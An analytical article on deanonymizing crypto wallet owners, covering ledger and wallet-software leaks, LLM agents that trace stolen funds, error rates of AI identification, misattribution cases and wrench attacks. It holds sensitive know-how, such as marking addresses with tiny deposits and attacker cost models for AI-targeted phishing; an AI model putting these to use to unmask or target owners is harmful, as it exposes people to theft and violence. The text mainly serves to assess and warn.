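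Béres and colleagues argue that their method narrows a pool of accounts by about the same factor whatever the pool's size. If so, it would reduce the 216 million accounts in Smirnov and colleagues' study to about 71 million. Habits would be more useful for choosing among a handful of wallets that an attacker already suspects.

The test may also have been too easy. People who register two addresses under one public name aren't trying very hard to keep them apart, while someone hiding a second wallet might use it at different times and for different things.

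### Careless users of Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service meant to break the link between addresses. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 0.1 ether, and later withdraw it to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one.

Béres and colleagues looked for mistakes users made in the service's first months, from December 2019 to early April 2020. Some people withdrew to the same address that had made the deposit. Others set the same unusual fee by hand for both the deposit and the withdrawal, or sent money directly between their old and new addresses.

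| Size of deposit | Withdrawals | Linked to a deposit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 1,272 | 218 | 17.1% |
| 1 ether | 833 | 110 | 13.2% |
| 10 ether | 738 | 60 | 8.1% |
| 100 ether | 132 | 7 | 5.3% |

People who moved more money seem to have been more careful, though the last row is based on very few cases. Nobody confirmed the links. A withdrawal to the same address that made the deposit is hard to explain unless one person made both, but a payment between a depositor's address and a withdrawer's could also be between two people who know each other.

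Most users whose transactions the researchers linked had left their money in the mixer for less than a day. If an attacker assumed that everyone did this, the average anonymity set for 0.1 ether would shrink from 400 to about 12. But the linked users were the careless ones, and the assumption would lead to the wrong person whenever someone had waited longer. Careless users also weaken everyone else's protection, because each deposit that an attacker can match to a withdrawal leaves one fewer for other users to hide among. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) looks for reused addresses and similar links on three blockchains, with data up to August 2024.

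An attacker can also mark an address by sending it a tiny amount of ether, chosen so that the balance ends in recognizable digits. Ether balances have 18 decimal places, and the last nine are worth almost nothing. If the owner then moves the whole balance through a service that hides transfers, the same digits may appear at the receiving address. Béres and colleagues estimated that such a mark would survive about 22% of the time at addresses with at most 50 transactions, and less often at busier ones.

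### What wallet software gives away

Wallet software can reveal that several addresses share an owner, even if the owner avoids all these mistakes on the ledger. A wallet doesn't store the whole blockchain, so it has to send an address to a server to show the balance. If it sends several addresses together, whoever runs the server can tell that they probably belong to the same person.

Wang and colleagues tested 85 popular wallets that run as browser extensions, with 35.16 million users in total, and identified five privacy threats:

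| Threat | How it works |
|---|---|
| Address linking | The wallet sends several addresses to a server in one request or within milliseconds of each other |
| Fingerprinting | Wallets announce themselves to web pages, and the combination a person has installed helps to recognize them |
| Failed disconnection | A site can still read an address after the user has disconnected the wallet |
| Cross-site tracking | Different sites can recognize the same wallet user |
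| Identification through hidden frames | An invisible part of an unrelated web page obtains the wallet address |

Turnkey's *The case for embedded wallet infra as a foundation for onchain privacy* reports that 17 of the 85 wallets exposed links between addresses. It also reports that 36 wallets announced themselves to web pages, and that 22 of those kept revealing an address after an application sent a proper disconnect command. Turnkey sells a competing type of wallet, so it has an interest in making extensions look bad, but it attributes the counts to the study.

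Hidden frames are the most direct way to link a wallet to a name. The Hacker News reports in *Study of 85 Crypto Wallet Extensions Finds Address Leaks* (2026) that a site that already has a visitor's name or email could attach it to the visitor's wallet. (This security news outlet is unrelated to the forum in the preprint's experiments.) The outlet stresses that the wallets were working as designed and that nobody hacked them. Coinbase Wallet and Coin98 fixed the most far-reaching problem after the researchers reported it, and Hana Wallet fixed it later, but Turnkey says that several of the largest wallets didn't accept that it was a defect.

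An earlier study, *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?* (Ferreira Torres, Willi and Shinde, 2023), reported that 13 of 100 wallets and 211 of 616 blockchain applications leaked the user's address to third parties. It counted leaks of single addresses, not links between them, so we can't tell from the two results whether wallets have become worse. Also in 2023, the popular wallet MetaMask stopped revealing all of a user's accounts together when the user connected to an application, according to The Block's *MetaMask fixes privacy issue that linked accounts together*.

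Unlike the ledger, these signals aren't public, so a stranger with an AI agent would have to run a website that the target visits or get records from a company that runs the servers. There are many such companies, though. In a test described in *The next great wallet will be private*, an article on ethereum.org, the average wallet contacted about 14 internet domains, but one wallet sent nothing when first opened.

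### What AI adds on the blockchain

Machine learning can help investigators find mistakes in clusters. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to place addresses from the same cluster close together and others far apart. If a cluster contains two groups that the network places far apart, the method flags the merge as suspicious and can split them. But the network was trained on clusters built with the usual rules, so it may repeat some of their mistakes.

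LLM agents can also try to follow money through several transfers and decide when to stop. *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22 well-documented thefts and other attacks on Ethereum. Its agent, ChainSleuth, looks up transactions, chooses which transfers to follow and can go back if a branch seems wrong.

In one test, the agent received a starting address and had to reconstruct the path of the stolen funds. The researchers scored the reconstruction by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when both are high. They also measured over-expansion, or how much a method continued past the end of the verified trail.

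| Method | Complete paths | F1 | Over-expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.6-27B | 66.5% | 0.734 | 0.116 |
| Same agent with a fraud detector | 76.0% | 0.628 | 0.221 |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.9% | 0.541 | 0.185 |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.2% | 0.202 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression, the best older method by F1 | 42.6% | 0.432 | 0.590 |

The best agent was much better than the older methods, mainly because it stopped following branches at the right point. Following too many branches is a common failure in this task, since stolen money often passes through busy services that deal with thousands of unrelated people. Giving the agent a fraud detector helped it complete more paths but also led it down more wrong ones.

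The agent did much worse when it had to find the starting address itself. Its best F1 score was 0.375, and only about 31% of the transfers it selected belonged to the verified trail. Its score fell to 0.306 when the researchers supplied the correct starting address, which should have made the task easier. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only 22 tasks. A random forest, a simple statistical model, beat the agent with a score of 0.588 when given the same help.

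Some of the failures had little to do with tracing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used its tools as required only 10% of the time in the path test and often gave answers in an invalid format. He and colleagues tested only LLMs that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial LLMs might do considerably better. On the other hand, an LLM may have seen published reports on these famous cases in training, whereas no such reports exist for an ordinary wallet owner's transfers.

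*RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also automates part of the work, by labelling addresses. Its agent reads reports about a theft, extracts the addresses and amounts, and collects the surrounding transactions. It rates each address for signs of money laundering, such as funds that arrive from many places and quickly move on, and follows the money only from addresses it rates as high risk. On the theft from the exchange Bybit, its ratings agreed with experts' 84.1% of the time. This was a single case, and even at that rate, an expert would probably disagree with several ratings on a long trail.

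### From a trail to a name

Following money is a separate task from finding an owner's other addresses. If Alice pays her rent in ether, an agent can trace the payment to her landlord, but the landlord's address isn't hers. To cluster addresses by owner, the agent has to establish which transfers stayed within one person's wallets. Even a perfect cluster doesn't include the owner's name.

Research papers can blur this difference. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Account*, call their method "de-anonymization", but it sorts Ethereum accounts into six types by their behaviour. Knowing that an address belongs to some exchange or some scammer helps an investigator but doesn't identify a person, and neither do RiskTagger's labels.

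Analytics companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic try to fill this gap by adding labels to clusters. An investigator can label a service by trading with it and noting which addresses it uses, as the researchers did with Changelly. If the clustering is right, that label applies to every address in the cluster. Möser and Narayanan note that such companies may have better data than academics but rarely share it, so their accuracy is hard for outsiders to check.

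These labels mostly identify businesses, but large exchanges generally have to verify their customers' identities. When a trail reaches a deposit address at an exchange, the public record doesn't show which customer the address belongs to, but the exchange knows. It also knows where that customer has sent withdrawals, so it could use clustering to look for the customer's other wallets.

Police can demand the customer's name from the exchange, often after an analytics company has identified which exchange it is. A thief or a former spouse normally can't, however good their AI agent is at tracing transactions. They would need a corrupt employee, a leak, or a disclosure like the one in the Celsius bankruptcy.

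## How reliable a link from wallet to person would be

To name a wallet's owner, an attacker has to correctly match a social media account to a person and the account's posts to a wallet address. No published study seems to have measured both steps on the same people, but the error rates of the separate steps give some idea of how often the identification would be wrong.

### Errors along the chain

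Suppose an attacker studies 1,000 pseudonymous accounts whose owners all have a wallet and can in principle be found. Each step has 50% recall and 90% precision, and success at one is independent of success at the other.

| | Account to person | Posts to wallet | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 556 | 556 | 309 |
| Correct | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 81% |

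The attacker links 309 names to wallets, and 59 of those links are wrong. If a third step with the same rates linked each wallet to the owner's other wallets, precision would fall to 73% and recall to 12.5%.

These numbers are only an illustration. Multiplying the published results instead would be a mistake, because they describe different people. The agent's best scores are for Hacker News users who had advertised their LinkedIn pages, while the Ethereum identification rates are for addresses tested with true facts from the ledger.

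The assumption of independence makes little difference to precision. If each match is right 90% of the time among the accounts where the attacker makes both, then both are right for 80% to 90% of those accounts, however the errors are related. Recall depends much more on the assumption and could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It would be above 25% if people who talk freely about their lives also talk freely about their trades, and below 25% if people keep a separate account for crypto and never mention their job there.

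An attacker can sometimes do better than 81% by checking one match against the other. If the agent names someone in Melbourne and the wallet is active only during Melbourne's waking hours, that weakly supports the match. A payment from the wallet to a club that lists the same person as a member would be much stronger evidence. But an attacker who already has a name in mind may also mistake coincidences for confirmation.

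### Starting from an account or from a wallet

The attack Smirnov and colleagues studied starts with a known identity, such as a social media profile, and looks for the matching address. This is easier than the reverse because the blockchain's ledger is complete and searchable. If the person traded on that blockchain under their own address, the address is in the data. The attacker can also count how many other addresses fit the same clues, and decline to name a match if there are too many.

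A thief who has found an address with a large balance faces a harder problem, because the thief has to find a post that describes one of the wallet's trades and there is no complete list of posts to search. Some posts are in private groups, some have disappeared, and most owners have probably never posted about the trade. The thief also can't count how many other people would match the wallet, because most people's trades and habits aren't public.

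Searching more accounts also produces more coincidental matches. If a million accounts discuss crypto, and each unrelated account has a one in 100,000 chance of seeming to fit the wallet, about ten will fit by accident. If there is only a 5% chance that the owner is among the million, any one of the accounts that fit has less than a 0.5% chance of being the owner's. False matches are more likely for a busy wallet, since it has more trades that a vague post could match.

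A thief with no particular target could avoid this problem by trying to match thousands of accounts to wallets and keeping the rich matches. But those may be wrong more often than the rest. Smirnov and colleagues found that very active addresses, such as those of bots and exchanges, act as noise because they fit so many clues. Those addresses probably also hold more money than an ordinary user's.

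### Targets without a match

The match prior is the probability, before any evidence, that a target has a true match among the candidates. It was 100% in the main experiments of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, but a real attacker can't expect that with wallets. Someone who posts about buying ether may keep it at an exchange, use a different blockchain or have invented the purchase, and in each case there is no address to find.

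Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how the match prior, π, affects precision:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi\,(R+W)+(1-\pi)\,F}$$

R is recall, also called the true positive rate. W is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker picks the wrong candidate. F is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names anyone, which is always an error.

Suppose the three rates are 0.5, 0.03 and 0.02, and the attacker investigates 10,000 targets:

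| Targets with a match | Correct names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| One in ten | 500 | 30 | 180 | 70% |
| One in a hundred | 50 | 3 | 198 | 20% |

The attack performs equally well in every row, finding half of the people it could find. Precision falls because there are more people for whom any guess would be wrong. An attacker who tested the method on friends with known wallets would measure 94% precision and might expect the same for strangers.

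The effect compounds across the two steps. If both steps had these rates and every target had a match at each, about 89% of the final attributions would be right. If one target in ten had a match at each step, about 50% would be right.

The attacker can respond by demanding stronger evidence. To keep 90% precision when one target in a hundred has a match, the attacker would have to name somebody for no more than about one in 3,900 of the targets without a match, instead of one in 50. A cut-off that strict would normally reduce recall a lot. It might be easier to choose targets who are more likely to have a match, such as people who say they keep their coins in their own wallet.

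### The claim about one match in 10,000

A result from Lermen and colleagues seems to make this problem much less serious. They write that their attacks still had a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. If so, an attacker could search a large population in which hardly anyone was identifiable and still trust the few matches it returned.

The result comes from the experiment with older and newer Reddit comments. The researchers ran the attack on 5,000 users who had a match among the candidates and 5,000 who didn't, measured the three rates, and used the formula to calculate precision for other match priors. They did this only for two weaker versions of the attack, which lacked the tournament. The tournament ranks targets against each other, so its results for one mix of targets can't be used to calculate results for another.

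A sample of 5,000 users without a match is too small to support the claim of 90% precision. If 1,000 of 10 million targets have a match, a recall of 9% gives 90 correct names. For 90% precision, the attack can then wrongly name at most ten of the other 9,999,000 people, or about one in a million. If it had named just one of the 5,000 users without a match, the measured rate would have been one in 5,000, and precision would have been only about 4%. The researchers could therefore have calculated 90% only if the attack named none of the 5,000 at the cut-off used for that figure.

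When the observed rate is zero, the last term in the formula's denominator disappears and π cancels out, leaving R / (R + W). The calculated precision is then the same whether one target in 10,000 has a match or one in a billion. This is probably why recall levels off at 9% in the researchers' graph.

After no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could still be up to about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n for an event that hasn't happened in n independent trials. Among 10 million targets, an error rate of 0.06% would produce about 6,000 wrong names alongside the 90 correct ones, a precision of 1.5%.

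That is the pessimistic end of the range, but a more typical case isn't much better. Suppose the cut-off is just above the highest score among the 5,000 users. The next user without a match then has about a one in 5,000 chance of scoring higher, and precision is again about 4%. To show that the rate of false matches was below one in a million, the researchers would have needed to test about three million users without a match and find no errors.

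This recalculation is not in the preprint. The appendix derives the formula and plots more results, but it doesn't report how many wrong names the attack gave or a margin of error for the 9%. Lermen and colleagues say that the measurement varies a lot at low match priors. They give this as a reason for not testing their strongest attack, though it affects the weaker ones just as much.

In the experiment, about 450 correct matches, 9% of 5,000, must have scored higher than every user without a match. Even if the true error rate for such users were 0.06%, precision would be about 94% if one target in ten had a match and 60% if one in a hundred did, ignoring wrong guesses about people who do have a match. The data therefore support trusting the most confident guesses when matches are fairly common, but provide very little evidence about precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match.

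### Whether the error rates apply to crypto users

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, because many of the people they tested had linked their accounts openly. But they argue that the false positive rate should hold in the real world, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about an average profile than about those in the tests. A guess should therefore probably be correct in any setting.

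That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same. Suppose the attack in the table above is used on more careful people and its recall drops from 50% to 10%, while the other two rates don't change. It then produces as many wrong names as before but far fewer right ones, so precision falls from 94% to 77% if everyone has a match, and from 70% to 32% if one in ten does.

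The rate of wrong guesses also varied between groups within the preprint. The agent named the wrong person in 3% of its attempts on career posters, 6% on scientists, 7% on Hacker News users and 20% on academics. The academics' figure is based on only 25 people, so the true differences could be smaller, but these results aren't good evidence for a single error rate that applies everywhere.

The researchers' argument is fairly convincing for crypto users who simply keep their accounts apart. An account that discusses only trades gives the agent little identifying information, so the agent should usually abstain, as it did with most of the career posters. Keeping accounts apart therefore mainly lowers recall.

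A deliberately false clue can lead to a wrong name instead of no name. Smirnov and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen, because all the clues they tested were true.

Crypto users can plant unusually convincing false clues because the ledger is public. Someone could look up a famous wallet, see that it bought 48,213 units of an obscure token that afternoon, and claim the purchase as their own in a post. The amount, token and time would together match only that wallet, which belongs to someone else. A trader who wants followers or a scammer who wants to look rich has an obvious reason to do this. Nobody in the Reddit experiments had a comparable reason to imitate another user.

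An attacker could guard against this by giving more weight to posts made before the trade, because a stranger's purchase is much harder to announce in advance than to claim once it is on the ledger. But most posts about trades probably come afterwards.

Researchers could measure all of this with consenting volunteers, as Paleka and colleagues did for their dossiers. The volunteers would include people with and without wallets, and the researchers would ask some of them to mislead the agent. The rate of wrong guesses about crypto users is unknown until someone runs such a test.

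### A bet on Polymarket

Attempts to link wallets to people in the news suggest how such mistakes happen. In January 2026, a user of Polymarket, a site for betting on real-world events, made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. The user had bet about $32,000 shortly before American forces captured Maduro, so many people suspected inside knowledge. According to GBH's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026), online sleuths tried and failed to identify the trader.

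CryptoPotato's *Maduro Bet Controversy* describes viral posts that claimed a "99% match" between the trader and politically connected wallets. The claim relied on the timing and size of transfers through an exchange, which is much the same reasoning as matching a post about a trade to an address.

The analytics company Bubblemaps then found about 20 other wallets that fit the same assumptions, according to Whale Alert's *Bubblemaps refutes viral claim linking large Polymarket ‘Yes’ bet to WLFI cofounder* (2026). Bubblemaps pointed out that the two transfers were a day apart and that the analysis had looked at only one asset. The trader could also have paid from a bank account, from an existing balance or in several smaller amounts.

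If one of the 21 wallets had to be the right one and nothing else distinguished them, each would have about a 5% chance of being it. The real chance would be lower, because the money could have come from somewhere else entirely. The 99% figure was therefore not the probability that the accused person placed the bet. The original analysts had found a candidate that fit well but apparently hadn't counted how many others did.

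In Wealth Professional's *A trader’s US$410,000 Maduro bet win puts prediction markets on insider-trading watch*, a Chainalysis spokesperson said the trader's winnings had left through a major American exchange with no obvious attempt to disguise them. The exchange could probably have looked up the customer's name, while the public had only coincidences to go on.

### False alarms about Satoshi's coins

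Bitcoin's inventor, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, is also thought to be the largest holder of bitcoin. *Top BTC Holders* (2026), from Arkham, a company that labels blockchain addresses, attributes about 1.096 million bitcoin to Satoshi. Most of the labels behind this figure are inferences from the "Patoshi pattern", a set of regularities in the blocks that one early miner produced.

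On 5 December 2026, someone moved 50 bitcoin untouched since a miner earned them in December 2009. Arkham's platform first labelled the address as Satoshi's, then removed the label, according to the Korean news report *아캄, 2월엔 위조 스크린샷, 12월엔 시스템 내부 라벨 조작…가짜 사토시 소동 반복* (채, 2026). Bitcoin's price dipped below $43,000 as the rumour spread and returned to $44,000 after analysts rejected it.

There are conflicting accounts of how the label got there. IT之家's *Arkham 回应“中本聪钱包异动”* (2026) reported that Arkham said hackers had broken into its system and added false Satoshi labels. But 채's article also describes a post on Arkham's official X account calling claims of compromised labels false. Either way, users who trusted the platform that day saw the wrong owner. An AI agent that looked up the address would probably have repeated the mistake and could have cited an apparently reputable source for it.

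东方财富网's *Arkham：50枚BTC交易可能系一早期巨鲸所为 而非中本聪* (2026) reports that Arkham considered the address consistent with the Patoshi pattern, which pointed to Satoshi. However, 130 other early rewards of 50 bitcoin had moved since 3 December, 124 of them in the same way. Arkham gave more weight to this behaviour and concluded that the rewards probably all belonged to another early holder.

Two days later, coins at four more addresses in the Patoshi set had moved. Tomlin (2026) argued in *These Patoshi moves are probably not Satoshi* that these didn't belong in the set either. His evidence was their nonces, the numbers miners keep changing until they produce a valid block.

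These errors don't show that most of the Satoshi labels are wrong. If Satoshi is dead or determined never to spend the coins, any that move are likely to be mislabelled coins that belong to somebody else. But nobody can check the label on a coin that hasn't moved, and most of the 1.096 million haven't.

### Naming the inventor

In April 2026, The New York Times named the British cryptographer Adam Back as the most compelling candidate so far for Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, based on biographical parallels and an AI-assisted analysis of his writing, according to Quartz (2026). Back denied it. He said investigators keep finding connections between him and Bitcoin because he has worked on cryptography, online privacy and electronic cash since about 1992.

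His explanation is reasonable, whether or not the newspaper is right. Any plausible inventor of Bitcoin would have read the same papers, used the same technical terms and cared about the same problems. These similarities overlap, like the clues about popular tokens that people tend to use together, so ten of them may be only slightly stronger evidence than two or three. The match prior is also uncertain, because the real inventor may never have been on the list of suspects. A comparison of writing styles would still find a closest match on the list in that case.

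Schneier, in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?* (2026), had no firm opinion and called the New York Times article "convincing, but it's written to be convincing." Roberts (2026), in *The New York Times says it found Satoshi Nakamoto*, was more openly sceptical and answered the claim with "Not so fast". An AI agent's report deserves the same caution as the newspaper's, because it presents the evidence for the candidate the agent chose, and a reader can't easily tell how good a case the agent could have made for somebody else.

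The Satoshi case also suggests a limit on what agents can do. Lermen and colleagues write that LLMs use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize, and that their main advantage is lower cost. On that view, an agent is unlikely to identify someone whom capable people have failed to find after many years of trying. An agent can sometimes outperform people, as the one that wrote dossiers did when it eventually answered more questions correctly than the professionals, but it can't find a clue that was never recorded anywhere it can look.

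### What would settle an attribution

Official attributions can be more reliable because investigators have more evidence than posts and coincidences. Waqas (2026), in *FBI Links 628 Crypto Wallet Addresses to North Korea’s Binance Hack*, reports that the FBI tied 628 addresses to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, after the theft of $6.3 billion. The FBI could start from the theft, which was recorded on the ledger, and could in principle obtain records that aren't public. Its task was also easier because it named a group, not the person who controlled each address.

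Even a correct link between a person and a wallet may not show who made a particular payment. In November 2026, an analyst noticed that $2.57 million drained from a wallet had gone to an address previously linked to a crypto influencer. Baird (2026), writing for The Block, reported that the influencer denied being behind the transactions. The earlier link could have been wrong, or someone else could have gained access to the influencer's wallet. Anyone can also send money to an address without its owner's consent.

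Cases like these can't provide an error rate, because they are the disputed attributions that make the news. A correct attribution may lead to a tax bill without publicity, and a mistaken one may go unnoticed because nobody tells the person concerned.

A wallet's owner can prove control of an address by using the secret number behind it to sign a message, without moving any money. Social media accounts often lack such a test. But someone wrongly named as the owner can't prove their innocence by failing to sign, because a real owner who wanted to stay hidden would also not sign.

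## What identification exposes a wallet owner to, and who benefits from it

Someone who learns who owns a wallet can read its balance and history but can't spend from it. To take the money, a thief has to use violence, threats or deception to make the owner send it or hand over either the private key (the secret number behind the address) or the recovery phrase (a list of words from which wallet software can restore that key). Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that when people hold their own keys, there is no bank to stop a transfer, so a thief who gets the key can move the money quickly.

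### How many owners are attacked

Crypto users call a violent theft of this kind a wrench attack, after a web comic whose characters plan to beat a password out of someone with a $5 wrench instead of breaking the encryption. Jameson Lopp, co-founder of the Bitcoin security company Casa, keeps the best-known public list, which draws on news reports and court cases. According to The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026), he recorded about 70 attacks in 2025, compared with 41 in 2024 and 36 in 2021, the next-highest years.

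Other counts differ, partly because they cover different places and periods:

| Who counted | Where | Period | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopp | Worldwide | 2025 | About 70 |
| TRM Labs | Worldwide | 2025 | About 60 |
| CertiK | Worldwide | January–April 2026 | 34 |
| Chainalysis | France | 2025 | 19 |
| Chainalysis | France | First half of 2026 | 30 |
| French interior minister | France | As of late June 2026 | More than 70 |

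The *2026 Wrench Attacks Overview* (2026) from the security company CertiK lists 34 verified cases worldwide, up from 24 in the same months of 2025. But CryptoSlate's *IRL crypto threats* (2026) reports that the French interior ministry had identified 41 incidents in France alone by about mid-April. The ministry may use a broader definition, but counts based on public reports clearly miss many attacks.

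*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) is the first comprehensive academic study of the subject. Of the 147 incidents it took from news articles, 144 came from Lopp's list, so it isn't an independent check on that list. The study kept only the 105 incidents that met a legal definition, so Lopp's totals probably include some cases that a stricter count would leave out.

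Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two of these to the police. Some feared that coming forward as crypto owners would make them targets again.

In a 2025 talk, *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp used this result to suggest that he knows of only about a quarter of all attacks. Eleven cases are too few to support that estimate. If two of 11 victims went to the police, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, even if the interviewees were typical. Lopp also mentioned that the study had found 672 forum posts about physical attacks, more than three times the number of attacks on his list. Most of those posts only discussed the subject. The 672 posts contained reports of 54 incidents, and the researchers accepted three as wrench attacks.

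Lopp is probably right that many attacks go unrecorded, but nobody knows how many. The trend is also uncertain, because his news alerts are in English and he says more people now send him cases. Some of the increase may come from better reporting.

### What the attackers get

Criminals stole a record $58 million in violent crypto attacks in 2025 and more than $30 million in the first half of 2026, according to Chainalysis figures reported in The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* puts confirmed losses for 2025 lower, at $40.9 million.

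Attacks have become more frequent but less successful. Chainalysis found that 67% of attempts led to a payment in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 up to late June. It attributes the fall to a wave of indiscriminate attacks in France, where earlier attackers had chosen their victims more carefully. If that is right, many of today's attackers lack good information about who is worth attacking, and a reliable way to identify wallet owners would give it to them. Owners may also have become better at protecting their funds.

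Wallet owners' relatives or acquaintances were the targets in about 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, and in more than 40% of cases in France. Police arrested five people for allegedly dousing an influencer's father with gasoline (Garcia, 2026, *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault*). A person who publishes trades under their own name may therefore endanger relatives who own no crypto.

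### How attackers found their victims

News reports often don't explain why an attacker chose a particular person. Among the 105 attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, 27 victims were crypto professionals or public figures, and 11 had a prior relationship with the attacker. About 25 attacks involved people who had met in person to trade. At least 42 attacks fit none of these groups, and the number is higher if the groups overlap.

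Attackers in these groups did not need to unmask a pseudonymous account. Lopp describes criminals who email people advertising large cash trades and invite them to a hotel. One of the study's interviewees described a victim who repaid someone in bitcoin for a round of beer. That person saw the balance on the victim's phone, stabbed the victim and ran off with the phone.

Social media helps some attackers. Lopp believes that criminals watch for people who show off their wealth, and one security expert told The Block that many attacks follow from people "flexing their net worth in group chats". Both statements are expert opinions rather than counts of attacks. Cyber Security News reports that US prosecutors have alleged that one group tracked people believed to own large balances and, in July 2024, stole a hardware wallet (a small device that stores keys) from a home in New Mexico.

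Leaked records identify crypto holders even more directly. In 2024, a French tax official allegedly stole and sold files listing the names, addresses, phone numbers and holdings of wealthy crypto holders. In January 2026, the authorities made the case public, and Waltio, a company that prepares crypto tax reports, disclosed a separate breach affecting about 50,000 users. Chainalysis considers the stolen tax files the most likely cause of the wave of attacks in France, because the attacks became more frequent after January.

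The timing suggests the connection but doesn't prove it. The alleged theft took place more than a year before the acceleration, and publicity about the case could have inspired imitators who never saw the files. Chainalysis also cites the 93% of victims in France who were local residents as a sign of planning, but that is weaker evidence, since most people in France live there.

Coinbase, one of the largest crypto exchanges, had a similar leak in 2025. The Block reports that rogue customer service staff accessed many customers' identity records, including home addresses, phone numbers and government IDs. Exchanges collect such details to comply with "know your customer" rules. One person interviewed by Ordekian and colleagues said these rules create "a shopping list for criminals", who only have to decide which customers are easiest to reach.

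Such a list already contains most of what an AI agent would otherwise have to find. It connects a legal name to crypto without guesswork, and the French files allegedly included the holdings too. An agent would be more useful for filling gaps in a leak. The Week's *'Wrench attacks' are targeting wealthy crypto moguls* describes criminals who work out home addresses by cross-referencing stolen databases and paid sources, a kind of search that agents do well.

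Often one person finds the victim and someone else commits the violence. According to CoinGeek's *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks*, French police intelligence describes middlemen who hire people, mostly under 30, to carry out the kidnapping and extortion. The organisers of such a network could buy a list of names or pay for an AI search, so the attackers would need no technical skill.

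### Phishing and blackmail

Most thefts from individuals involve no violence. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports that Chainalysis counted 158,000 compromises of personal wallets in 2025, about three times as many as in 2022. The 70 or so physical attacks that Lopp recorded would be less than 0.05% of that total. He calls them "an extreme edge case" and thinks owners should worry more about social engineering, in which a criminal manipulates the victim into giving up the money.

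The most familiar form of attack is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that seems to come from an exchange or a wallet maker and asks the owner to enter a recovery phrase or approve a payment. An attacker who has linked a wallet to its owner can cite the date and amount of a real deposit, which many people would assume only the company could know. The Celsius court records exposed customers to this risk even if nobody ever found their wallet addresses.

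Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested AI-written phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and counted how many people in each clicked on a link in an email:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12% |
| Personalized by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
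| Researched and written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI first searched the web for information about each recipient, and 88% of the resulting profiles were accurate and useful. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI's messages could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, but it was clearly higher than the generic message's.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are more than two years old. Newer models would probably do the research better. The emails didn't use wallet records, and nobody loses their coins just by clicking a link. The study didn't measure how many people would go on to enter a recovery phrase, but the share must be much lower than the 54% who clicked.

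An identified owner may also face blackmail. A wallet's history can reveal payments to gambling sites or adult services, and an attacker could threaten to tell the owner's family or employer. Ordekian and colleagues found blackmail or verbal abuse in six of the incidents their interviewees described, but in only three of the 105 in the news. This difference suggests that lists based on news reports are especially likely to miss threats that never lead to violence. The interviewees' blackmailers used things like intimate pictures and threats of legal action rather than blockchain records.

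### The attacker's costs and gains

Running an agent costs up to $4 per profile. Whether mass targeting is profitable at that price depends on how many owners the attacker finds, how often thefts succeed and how much each one brings in.

Suppose an attacker has matched 10,000 pseudonymous accounts to wallets, and 100 of the wallets hold at least $500,000. The agent can name one owner in four, as it did with the career posters on Reddit. For comparison, suppose a human investigator had the same success at $284 per account, the average cost of the professionals in Paleka and colleagues' study. Either way, the attacker would identify 25 of the rich owners, at these costs for each:

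| | AI agent | Human investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 10,000 accounts | $1,600 | $113,600 |
| Check balances first, then investigate 100 | $16 | $1,136 |

In this example, AI cuts the attacker's cost by a factor of 71, and checking the balances first cuts it by a factor of 100, so the public ledger helps the attacker more than AI does. A burglar has to guess an owner's wealth from a house or a car, but an attacker with a wallet address can look up the balance and ignore anyone who has too little to be worth targeting.

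The cost of a successful theft is

$$\text{Cost per theft}=\frac{\text{cost of finding an owner}+\text{cost of attacking that owner}}{\text{share of attacks that succeed}}$$

A phishing message costs almost nothing to send. An attacker who checks balances first, pays $16 to find each owner and can steal $500,000 breaks even if one owner in about 31,000 falls for the message. Without checking balances, the attacker would need one in about 310. If every wallet held only $500, the attacker would need one in 31. AI therefore makes it much more plausible for criminals to send personal messages to people with modest savings, who wouldn't have been worth a human investigator's time.

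Violence is different because the attack is expensive. If a crew costs $20,000 and succeeds 26% of the time, each successful theft costs about $77,000, and the $16 search adds almost nothing. Raising the success rate to 67%, the level Chainalysis reported for 2024, would lower the cost to about $30,000. A violent attacker would therefore benefit more from accurate information than from cheaper information. The gains can far exceed either cost. In one French case in 2026, intruders held a family for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000.

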